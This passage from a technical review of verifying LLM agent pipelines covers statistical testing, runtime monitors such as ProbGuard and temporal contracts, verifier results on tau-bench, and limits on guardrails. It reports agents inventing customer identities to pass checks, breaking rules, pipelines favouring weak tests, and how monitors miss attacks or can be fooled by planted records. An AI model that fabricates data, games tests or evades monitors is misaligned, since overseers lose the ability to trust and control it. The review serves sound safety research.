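Precision doesn't measure how many faults the checker misses. In a separate test, Liu removed or broke parts of ten working configurations, and the checker found all 42 faults with no false alarms. But these were the kinds of fault that its rules look for. Even if a configuration file is complete, the agent could still behave differently from what the file describes, because the code overrides one of its settings.

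### Does a more formal prompt help?

A prompt can also serve as a specification, with the model as its interpreter. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) tested whether more formal prompts make models follow a procedure more reliably. The procedure was a kindergarten maths tutor with three states: choosing a level, easy problems and hard problems. After each problem, the student could type MORE to stay at the same level or CHANGE to switch.

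Jin wrote four prompts for the tutor, ranging from a loose description (level 1) to numbered steps with explicit waits and fixed wording (level 4). Each model ran 20 times with each prompt on the same script of 21 turns. The score is the share of turns completed before the first mistake.

| Model | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 14.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
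| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | About 1 trillion (Jin's figure) | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT-5 did worse at level 4 partly because it followed the prompt too literally. The prompt tells the tutor to ask again after any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE". The student in the script types "more" in lower case, and ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected it. Jin counted the rejection as a mistake because no teacher would want it, but it follows the rule as written. A run that ended there scored only 6/21, or 0.29, however well it might have continued.

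Jin concludes that the best level of formality depends on a model's capacity. Three models are too few to show this, especially since they come from different companies and only ChatGPT-5 reasoned before answering. The prompts differed in content as well as formality. The level 1 prompt has no instruction to say whether an answer is right, and only the level 4 prompt covers what to do with an unclear reply such as "yes", but responses at every level were scored on both. Some of the improvement from level 1 to level 2 may therefore come from stating a requirement that level 1 omitted.

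The experiment covers one simple procedure, and Jin scored the results by hand. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more exact prompt brings a model closer to what the prompt's author wanted.

### When a partial formula still helps

Dantas and colleagues warn that verifying a pipeline against a wrong formula gives false assurance. One could reply that an incomplete formula still catches some errors, which is better than catching none.

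This reply holds if the formula is a *necessary* condition for what the author wants. Let $I$ be the set of runs the author would accept and $F$ the set the formula permits. The requirement is

$$I \subseteq F.$$

Any run that violates the formula then contains a real error, although a run that satisfies it may still be wrong. The weaker formula from the beginning of this section, $G(return \to O\,pass)$, meets this requirement. It accepts runs in which the code changed after passing, but every run that violates it returned code without any earlier pass.

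Such checks can find faults without anyone defining a correct answer. AgentProof, another tool in the review, extracts a graph from an agent's workflow and checks its structure. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval.

How much a partial check catches depends on which errors are present. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planners reliably expose undeclared objects, misused predicates and missing initial facts. Results from Rosa and colleagues and from Zuo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong files that a planner alone would have caught because they had no valid plan.

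| Model | Files that were wrong | Wrong files with no valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | None |

The test sets and planners differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But how much the planner could detect differed greatly between two models with almost the same error rate. A developer can't judge the value of a partial check without looking at the errors it misses.

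If the formula also forbids acceptable runs, enforcing it can make the pipeline worse. In another of Rosa and colleagues' experiments, 40 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 first attempts matched the reference exactly, but only 34 did after the model revised them using feedback from the checks and the critic. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but the system was prompting the model to repair files that were already correct.

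The reply is also weaker when developers use the formula to select runs or train models. The condition "the code passes its tests" catches real errors in each run. But if a pipeline writes tests and then code, and developers restart it until the code passes, they favour runs with weak tests, which catch the fewest errors.

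## What do tests and runtime checks establish about a random pipeline?

A developer whose formula matches their intention still has to find out whether a pipeline with random replies satisfies it. They can run the pipeline many times and count failures, build a simplified model of it and calculate the probability of failure, or check each run as it happens. Test runs give an estimate of how often future runs will fail, provided nothing changes. A calculation can update that estimate during a run, but it describes the simplified model, which may differ from the pipeline. A runtime check covers only the current run, but it can intervene before any harm occurs.

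### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a pipeline fails with unknown probability $p$, and $n$ independent test runs produce no failures. The probability of such a clean batch is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs this is 0.99%. A pipeline that fails in 1% of runs could therefore pass all 300 tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

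The 95% confidence applies to a single batch planned in advance. If a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes all 300 runs in its batch. The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but if each task always passes or always fails, only 30 of them are independent, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 9.5%.

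A contract or a temporal formula can serve as the pass condition, since every finished run either satisfies it or doesn't. The choice of condition matters more than the number of runs. If the test-then-code pipeline restarts until its code passes, the condition "the returned code passed its tests" holds in all 300 runs by design. In the small causal model used earlier, 23% of the returned programs are still wrong, so better tests would find about 68 failures.

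The inputs can come from a probabilistic program. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for writing such programs. In one example, the program draws a random path through a graph that links related harmful questions, then sends the model the questions along that path in order. The run passes if the model never gives a harmful answer, written as the temporal rule $G\,\neg harmful$. Because the program draws each conversation independently, standard confidence intervals apply to the pass rate.

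A bound estimated from sampled inputs holds only for the distribution those inputs were drawn from. Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that the model Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24% of the time under adversarial prompts. A rate measured on adversarial prompts doesn't apply to ordinary users' prompts, or vice versa.

A change to the prompt, the tools, the model or the scaffold also invalidates the bound, even if the developer doesn't know about the change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without telling anyone.

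### Tests for agents that never repeat themselves

Few agents pass every test, so Bhardwaj's method compares the pass rate with a required minimum. The verdict is "pass" if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or above the minimum, "fail" if it lies below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the minimum is 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

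This is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios could cost \$25,000 to \$75,000 with frontier models. A *sequential test* saves money by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one then takes about 54 runs on average, whichever is true, compared with about 100 for a fixed batch. (The paper prints 34 for the 80% case, but its own formula gives 54.)

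Bhardwaj also compares "fingerprints" of runs, which summarise features such as which tools the agent used. In the experiments, this comparison had 86% power to detect changes that pass/fail results had no power to detect. But a changed fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, which may be an improvement.

Many tasks have no known correct output to compare with. *Property-based testing* checks a general property of the output instead, and *metamorphic testing* checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, rewording a programming task without changing its meaning shouldn't affect whether the generated code works. As with tests for secrecy, the developer has to compare many runs of each wording. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists recent tools that adapt these methods to agents, including ToolFuzz for individual tools and ChainFuzzer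 for workflows with several tools. The paper finds no comprehensive framework that handles randomness across prompts, models, tools and memory.

### Solving a three-state Markov chain

A *Markov chain* has a finite set of states and a probability for each move from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current one. Consider the version of the test-then-code pipeline that starts again from call 1 after every failure, with weak and thorough tests equally likely. Three states are enough to describe it:

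| From | To "trying" | To "correct code returned" | To "wrong code returned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.175 |
| Correct code returned | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong code returned | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to temporal rules. The formula

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,[\,G\,\neg wrong\,]$$

is true in a state if a run from that state has at least a 90% chance of never returning wrong code. Let $x$ be that chance from "trying". The next step either leads back to the same state, returns correct code or returns wrong code, so

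$$x = 0.225\,x + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.175 \times 0, \qquad x = \frac{0.6}{0.775} \approx 0.77.$$

The formula is therefore false at the start. The result matches the 77% that the probabilistic program gave for passing runs. A larger chain has one equation per state, and a program called a probabilistic model checker can solve all the equations.

### How ProbGuard predicts unsafe actions

The states and probabilities are hard to get for a real agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns them from recorded runs. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state specifies whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

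ProbGuard estimates the probability of each move between these states by counting recorded moves. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", which gives a probability of 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count for every possible move, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. During a run, it looks up the probability that the robot will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

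Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
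| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the predictions are better than chance. However, ProbGuard still stops many runs that would have completed their tasks.

The method also works on systems without a language model. In a driving simulator, with a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on the safe test runs. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false alarm rate reached 100%.

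### What the states leave out

The stove example has the same state after one minute away from the kitchen as after nine, because the time limit hasn't passed in either case. ProbGuard would therefore calculate the same risk for both. Adding a state for each minute would fix this, but each extra state needs enough recorded runs to estimate its probabilities.

The test-then-code pipeline shows how large the error can be. Suppose the scaffold keeps its tests after a failure and repeats only call 2. A three-state chain learned from many runs of this loop would correctly predict an 82% chance of ending with correct code. After one failed attempt it would still predict 82%, because the pipeline is still in the state "trying". The true figure is 96%, because failures occur mostly when the tests are thorough, and thorough tests never accept wrong code. A monitor that applied a threshold of 0.9 to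 the chain's prediction would interrupt a run that was likely to end with correct code.

Sampling error adds to this. Wang and Wei calculate that learning a household chain accurately enough to keep errors within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but they used 30 per task. They present their results as evidence that the monitor is useful, and acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states. The chain was also learned from runs without warnings, and a warning can change how the agent behaves.

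### Does blocking unsafe actions make tasks safe?

Checking each proposed action doesn't require a model of the agent's future behavior, but stopping a bad action doesn't complete the task. The safe success rate (SSR), used earlier to score Agent-C, reflects both safety and task completion.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in 2,970 runs of the airline and retail tasks in $\tau$-bench. It compared a plain agent with two versions that plan each step and have a verifier check it before it runs. One of the verifiers also had the company's rules in its prompt. The agent could revise a rejected action, but the third attempt went through whatever the verdict. The same model planned, acted and verified.

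| Model | Tasks | Completed, plain agent | SSR, plain agent | Completed, verifier with rules | SSR, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule, but almost no tasks ended both safe and complete. The share of tasks that did (the SSR) was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and agent design.

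Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and the completion rate barely changed with one, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that blocking actions ruins tasks. The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra planning and checking, which multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

The rates are low partly because the verifier was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity, since an agent needs such a search to verify someone. But the most common violation on retail tasks was inventing customer details. In one run, the user declined to give any details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. GPT-OSS-20B used invented data in 93.7% of its retail runs. The 94.1% figure presumably excludes most of these actions, because otherwise the verifier would have blocked them.

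Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check in ordinary code that would reject any identifier not found in an earlier tool result. The existing results come from two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. Agent-C reached safe success rates of 36% to 81% on the same benchmark, with different rules and stronger models.

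The SSR also depends heavily on which rules count. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from $\tau^2$-bench, a related benchmark with three domains. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts with no violation rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. A single SSR can hide whether an agent broke a minor rule like this one or issued an unauthorised refund.

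### Alarms on harmless runs

A monitor can also flag runs with nothing wrong. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues measured this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. They wrote five general temporal rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

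The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, about one alarm in 42 would be correct.

Most of this imprecision comes from the traces. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and never has a chance to approve anything, so a rule requiring approval before a payment flags every payment. In $\tau$-bench, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of recorded runs.

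More specific rules distinguished attacks from harmless runs better. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule about payments flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only payments to people absent from earlier account records flagged 70.0% of attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs. This rule depends on those records being accurate, so an attacker who can plant a false record can make a payment look familiar.

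Xiao and colleagues' contracts stopped about the same share of attacks on the same benchmark as Kekatos and colleagues caught, with far fewer false alarms. In replays of recorded runs from 22 models, the contracts cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. But they used the benchmark's own list of legitimate recipients and actions for each task, which a deployed monitor often wouldn't have.

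Neither replay shows how many tasks a live monitor would cause to fail, because a blocked agent might find a safe way to finish or try another attack.

### Can the agent recover?

The best reply to the verifier tax is to have the monitor give the agent its next step. If an agent tries to issue a refund too early, Xiao and colleagues' monitor rejects the call and returns an instruction to check the policy first. They tested the monitor live with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with written procedures. The procedure permits the task's goal in some cases and forbids it in others.

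| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts with feedback | 90% | 98% |

The contracts stopped almost every forbidden task and interfered very little with the permitted ones. Their advantage over the other methods was greatest on tasks with many constraints. With ten or more constraints, the agent with contracts completed all of the permitted tasks, compared with 18% for an agent with the procedure in its prompt.

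This shows that strict enforcement doesn't have to stop agents from completing tasks. It is weaker evidence that feedback helps them recover, because Xiao and colleagues didn't test the same contracts without the feedback messages. The agent may have needed few corrections on permitted tasks. In the healthcare domain, where completion fell from 90% to 83%, the agent received the messages and could have retried but didn't.

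ProbGuard's results isolate the benefit of replanning more clearly, because both conditions used the same threshold. Warning the agent instead of stopping it raised completion from 10.42% to 47.74%, but it also raised unsafe runs from 2.60% to 14.07%. The agent could ignore the warning. Xiao and colleagues' monitor avoids this weakness by blocking the action and explaining the alternative.

Even the results from Sah and colleagues are less discouraging than they first appear. Among runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither, so the agents did poorly at these tasks with or without a rejection. Allowing more attempts would have made little difference, since the few agents that received three rejections in a row got the same reason each time.

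Feedback can't help with a violation that the monitor doesn't detect. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, and their contracts detected about 75% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the missed runs broke requirements that no contract covered.

The quality of the agent also limits recovery. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%.

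## Can a pipeline that writes its own structure be specified?

Test runs and monitors work on any pipeline, but most of the other methods start from a graph or program that exists before the run. Many current agents write part of that program themselves. The test-then-code pipeline could become:

```
P = call("Write a program for this task, using call and run: " + Q)
return execute(P)
```

`P` might be the four-line pipeline used so far. It might also skip the tests, write ten sets of them, or make a call that writes another program.

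A developer has to specify the nodes of a causal influence diagram in advance. Before the run, the developer can draw only the task, the program `P` and the reward. The tests have no node, so the diagram can't show an incentive to weaken them.

Typed cascades use acyclic graphs, so they can't represent generated loops, but a general probabilistic program can sample a program `P` and run it. This defines a distribution over runs, which a developer can study only by sampling. If some of the sampled programs never stop, the probabilities of the finished runs add up to less than 1.

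Contracts on the final result still make sense when a pipeline writes its own structure, but they can't be proved from the contracts of the steps until those steps exist. Type checking also has to wait for the steps, so the checker must run on each generated program. Temporal rules such as "no code before tests" need no change because they apply to the trace of any program. However, they can be checked only as the run proceeds, when the agent may already have spent the budget.

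### A checker that would solve the halting problem

Suppose a developer wants a checker that reads `P` and rejects exactly those programs that would return untested code. Let `M` be any program that has no outside effects, and consider this candidate for `P`:

```
simulate(M)
return call("Write code for this task: " + Q)
```

The pipeline returns untested code if `M` eventually stops, and otherwise runs forever without doing anything. A checker that was always right would therefore reveal whether `M` stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

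Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953 to properties of the result that a program returns. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate it for properties of the actions a program performs, because a program can do harm without returning a result. They call a property *behavioural* if, whenever two programs perform the same actions on every input, either both have the property or neither does. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit.

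The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. A language model alone does a finite amount of computation per token, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) attributes the problem to the loop that connects the model to a computer. If every output has a maximum length, an exact checker exists, because a finite table could list the forbidden outputs. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable property, no algorithm can construct such a checker from the length limit.

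A checker can reject every program that it can't prove safe. It will then reject infinitely many safe programs, but a real model might almost never write the ones it rejects, so the theorem doesn't show that checkers fail often.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a rule. This limit applies to predicting the action, but a monitor can instead check each action when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions if and only if it sees every action before it runs and can block it. In the example above, the monitor could block `return` whenever no test has passed.

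The difficulty returns if the harm lies in what the program delivers. A program might write an ordinary-looking file that does damage when something else runs it. A monitor that has to check the file before delivery runs into the original problem.

Another solution is to restrict the language, as Liu's bounded loop does, so that a checker can compute from a program's text a limit on how long it will run. The checker can then run the program and observe the result. If the program calls a model, though, the checker would have to try every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{5000}$ possible replies of 1,000 tokens.

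Type checkers avoid this by analyzing the program's text. They can reject a program because of a faulty branch that would never run, while accepting another program that behaves identically. Suppose `P` must return a value of type `Tested Code`, which only a successful `run` can produce. The type checker then rejects the program containing `M` without determining whether `M` stops, even though the program would do no harm if `M` never stopped.

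### Free code for long inputs

Tasks with inputs too long for one call allow a direct comparison of free and restricted structure. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model (called an RLM) first sees only facts about the input, such as its length and opening words.

In each round, the model writes code, the session runs it, and the model receives a short extract of the printed output. The code can call a model on any piece of the input, including inside a loop. The run ends when the code sets a variable called `Final`.

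A limit on *recursion depth* sets how deeply calls can nest. With a limit of 0, the code can't make sub-calls, and with a limit of 1, it can call an ordinary model. With a higher limit, the sub-calls can write and run their own code.

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. CodeQA contains questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to label almost every line of a long text and combine the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare pairs of lines. The table shows the average of the four scores.

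| Model | One direct call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 56 | 67 | 70 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 14 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 41 |

Both models gained a lot from writing code, but on average only GPT-5 gained from nesting it. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues think these spread into the sub-calls. However, its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 46 to 69 with deeper nesting.

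Costs were hard to predict. On OOLONG, GPT-5 at depth 2 cost \$1.10 per task on average, with a standard deviation of \$3.25. Zhang and colleagues leave guardrails and runaway sub-calls to future work.

### Typed operators instead of free code

In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) keep the stored input but don't let the model write code. Their system, λ-RLM, builds every program from a small set of typed operators. Here $[\alpha]$ is the type of lists whose items have type $\alpha$.

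| Operator | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | Text × Number → [Text] | Cut a text into $k$ pieces |
| PEEK | Text × Number × Number → Text | Extract the part between two positions |
| MAP | (α → β) × [α] → [β] | Apply a function to every item |
| FILTER | (α → Bool) × [α] → [α] | Keep the items that pass a test |
| REDUCE | (β × β → β) × [β] → β | Combine all the items into one |
| CONCAT | [Text] → Text | Join texts |
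| CROSS | [α] × [β] → [(α, β)] | Form every pair |
| M | Text → Text | Call the model |

One model call sees the length and the first 500 characters of the input and picks one of six task types. Ordinary code then looks up the plan for that type. If $\oplus$ is the plan's rule for combining results and $\tau$ is the longest text that a single call should read, the core of the plan is

$$\text{solve}(P) = \begin{cases} M(P) & \text{if } |P| \le \tau \\ \text{REDUCE}(\oplus,\ \text{MAP}(\text{solve},\ \text{SPLIT}(P, k))) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

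The recursion must end because every split produces shorter pieces. For an input of $n$ tokens, its depth is $d = \lceil \log_k (n/\tau) \rceil$, and the number of model calls is

$$k^d + 1,$$

including the call that picks the task type. With 100,000 tokens, $\tau = 10{,}000$ and $k = 2$, the depth is 4 and there are 17 calls. The paper describes this count as exact, but filtering can remove some calls, and plans that use the model to combine results need more.

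When ordinary code does the combining, Roy and colleagues also bound the cost of the recursion. If a call on $\tau$ tokens costs $C(\tau)$, then

$$\text{cost} \le \frac{nk}{\tau}\, C(\tau).$$

In the example, the bound is the price of 20 full-length calls, which a developer can compute before the run. Unrestricted code has no such bound.

According to a further theorem, $k = 2$ always has the lowest cost, but the proof minimises the upper bound and not the cost itself. Splitting the example input into ten pieces takes 11 calls instead of 17 and reads the same text. The paper's discussion of its experiments also lists $k = 2$ among the bad choices, because the pieces are too long.

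### Where each approach won

Roy and colleagues compared the two systems on nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. They used OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs, CodeQA and a search for one phrase in a long text, and ran each configuration twice. The table shows the average results for each tier of model strength.

| Models | Accuracy, free code | Accuracy, typed operators | Time, free code | Time, typed operators | Wins for typed operators |
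|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12.3% | 32.5% | 249 s | 61 s | 12 of 12 |
| Medium | 31.9% | 48.4% | 194 s | 48 s | 11 of 12 |
| Strong | 47.6% | 53.8% | 135 s | 39 s | 6 of 12 |

The typed operators were faster in every comparison and more accurate by 14.3 points on average. The paper's summary by task gives the average as 19.4, which doesn't match its results for the individual models.

Free code won seven of the 36 comparisons, six of them with strong models. Four of the seven were on CodeQA, where Llama-3.1-405B scored 62.1% with free code and 55.7% with the operators. Roy and colleagues attribute this win to the free code reading the repository several times and going back when a search failed, which the fixed plans can't do.

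The tested system also seems to differ from the published algorithm, which sends any input that fits the model's context window to the model without splitting it. Llama-3.1-405B has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the OOLONG-Pairs inputs ranged from 8,000 to 128,000. With that algorithm, λ-RLM should have scored about the same as a direct call on most of them. The direct calls scored 0.2% and λ-RLM scored 64.3%, so it must have split the shorter inputs too.

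λ-RLM both restricts the language and supplies a human-designed plan for each type of task. When Roy and colleagues replaced the operators with free code, Qwen3-8B lost 24.2 points on OOLONG, but that change removed the plan as well as the restriction.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the plan for splitting up a problem matters a great deal. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% with one call and 50.6% when it could write code freely. Adding hints in English about how to split the problems raised this to 65.6%, though the hints didn't restrict what the model could write. On the mathematics problems, free code alone cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0%.

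### Checking each piece as the model writes it

A scaffold can also let the model write the control flow, provided each piece passes a check before it runs. In *LACUNA*, a program contains calls such as `agent[Int]("count the late orders")`. When the program reaches such a call, the model writes Scala code for that position, and the compiler checks that the code produces an integer and uses only the names available there. The code may contain further `agent` calls, which are handled the same way.

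The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. Suppose the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence instead of the required number. Python would change the balance before the error appeared, but in LACUNA the balance stays at 100.

Type checking doesn't limit how deeply the calls nest. A hard task and an accidental infinite recursion can look the same from outside, so LACUNA provides an optional depth limit that stops the run with an error.

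The checks also interfere with ordinary work. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the generated code on retail tasks from $\tau^2$-bench. Across that benchmark's 392 tasks, the model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, though the paper's abstract calls the two "on par". Some of the gap may come from the model's lack of training in acting through typed Scala.

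Types can also carry a safety policy down a tree of agents whose shape nobody knows in advance. In the bibliography agent that Zhou and colleagues built, a generated program has the effect type `BibIO`, so any sub-agent it starts must have that type too. A parent can give a sub-agent a stricter policy but not a looser one. This restriction matters because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* shows.

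Their system, ELBA, also provides some evidence for letting a pipeline's structure depend on what an agent finds. CaMeL, the earlier defence, writes its whole program before reading any data. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. However, the Slack suite has only 21 user tasks, and the two systems differ in other ways.

Pact, a language presented in June 2026, applies step-by-step checking to plans. A coding agent's plan is usually a list of steps in English. Pact makes the plan a program in which questions to a person, tool calls and model calls are all typed expressions.

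The plan can grow during the run. A tool call can produce a new type that later data must match, and the model can write a sub-workflow or a policy that limits later steps. Pact checks each new piece against the surrounding program when the model produces it, and a recovery mechanism handles pieces that fail. Its developers report that it uses just over a third of the output tokens and half the running time of baselines that use assertions. These figures don't measure the quality of the plans.

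### Composing causal models

A similar approach may be possible for incentives. A developer could prepare a small causal model for each kind of call and join the models once the generated program shows how the calls connect. Benthall and Lujan give rules for joining such models, though their examples come from economics.

The *bridge* is the set of open inputs where two models join. Let $D_2$ be the second model's decisions, $Pa_{D_2}$ the information available for those decisions, and $U_2$ the model's utilities. If the bridge is d-separated from $U_2$ given $D_2$ and $Pa_{D_2}$, the best policy for the second model doesn't depend on the policy in the first. An analyst can then solve the second model for each value of the bridge and use the results to solve the first.

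In the test-then-code pipeline, the bridge between the two calls is the task and the tests. Like the solubility condition for value of information, this condition holds if call 2 sees the tests and fails if a developer hides them from it.

The saving depends on how many values the bridge can take. With 1,000 possible policies for each call, a joint search covers a million combinations. If the bridge has ten possible values, solving the models in sequence takes about 11,000 steps. But an agent that passes its whole history to the next call has a bridge with an enormous number of possible values.

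Benthall and Lujan represent loops with a *structural causal decision process*, which repeats one model and feeds its final values back into its open inputs. It could describe an agent that revises its code until the tests pass. But every round must have the same graph, so a program that adds new kinds of step as it runs would need a new model. Analyzing a generated program would also come too late to guide the training of the language model that wrote it.

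### Is fixed structure a handicap?

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) compare free code to GOTO, an early programming command that could jump to any line. Programmers gave it up for loops and branches, which were less flexible but easier to reason about. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) similarly argues for keeping the workflow in ordinary code, so that the scaffold enforces each rule instead of relying on the model to follow it.

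In Ehrlich and Blackman's system, the model specifies an operation to apply to every item of a list, and the scaffold runs the loop. A sub-agent that delegates work must also state what work it will do itself. Ehrlich and Blackman regard this requirement as a structural guarantee that delegation ends. However, a chain of agents that each keep a trivial job, such as formatting the reply, would meet the requirement and could continue forever.

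With Claude Opus 4.6, the company's coding agent beat Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. The company was testing its own product, and the test doesn't compare restricted structure with free code because neither system was an RLM.

The opposing argument is that a fixed set of operators contains only the strategies its designers thought of, so it becomes a greater disadvantage as models improve. The results from Roy and colleagues fit this view, since the operators' lead shrinks from 20 points with weak models to 6 with strong ones. Even the strong models they tested are well behind the current frontier.

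However, better models may not always benefit from free code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) found that GPT-5 as an RLM did well on exact counting but less well on questions about several documents. On seven reading tasks in *SEER* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to work as an RLM scored 42.6, compared with 52.3 for the untrained model reading the text directly, though *SEER* does not treat this as a negative result for RLMs.

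The two sides are partly arguing about different properties. Limiting cost or analyzing incentives before training requires knowing some of the structure in advance, but types or a monitor can enforce a ban on certain actions however the program loops. To enforce such a ban, restricting the actions and leaving the control flow free constrains the program less than a fixed set of operators does.

Whether fixed control flow improves accuracy is still open, because no experiment has separated the effect of restricting the model from the effect of giving it a plan. A fair comparison would test free code and typed operators, each with and without the same human-written plan, while keeping the model, tools and token budget the same. Without the plan, a model using typed operators would have to arrange them itself. The tasks should include some that the operators' designers hadn't seen, and the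 comparison should be repeated with several generations of models, including current ones.

If free code with the plan performs as well as typed operators with the plan, λ-RLM's advantage came from human knowledge of the tasks. If typed operators still perform better with the strongest models, the restriction itself helps. The experiment should also record the most expensive runs and the safe success rate, since a firm limit on cost or harm may be worth a small loss of accuracy.
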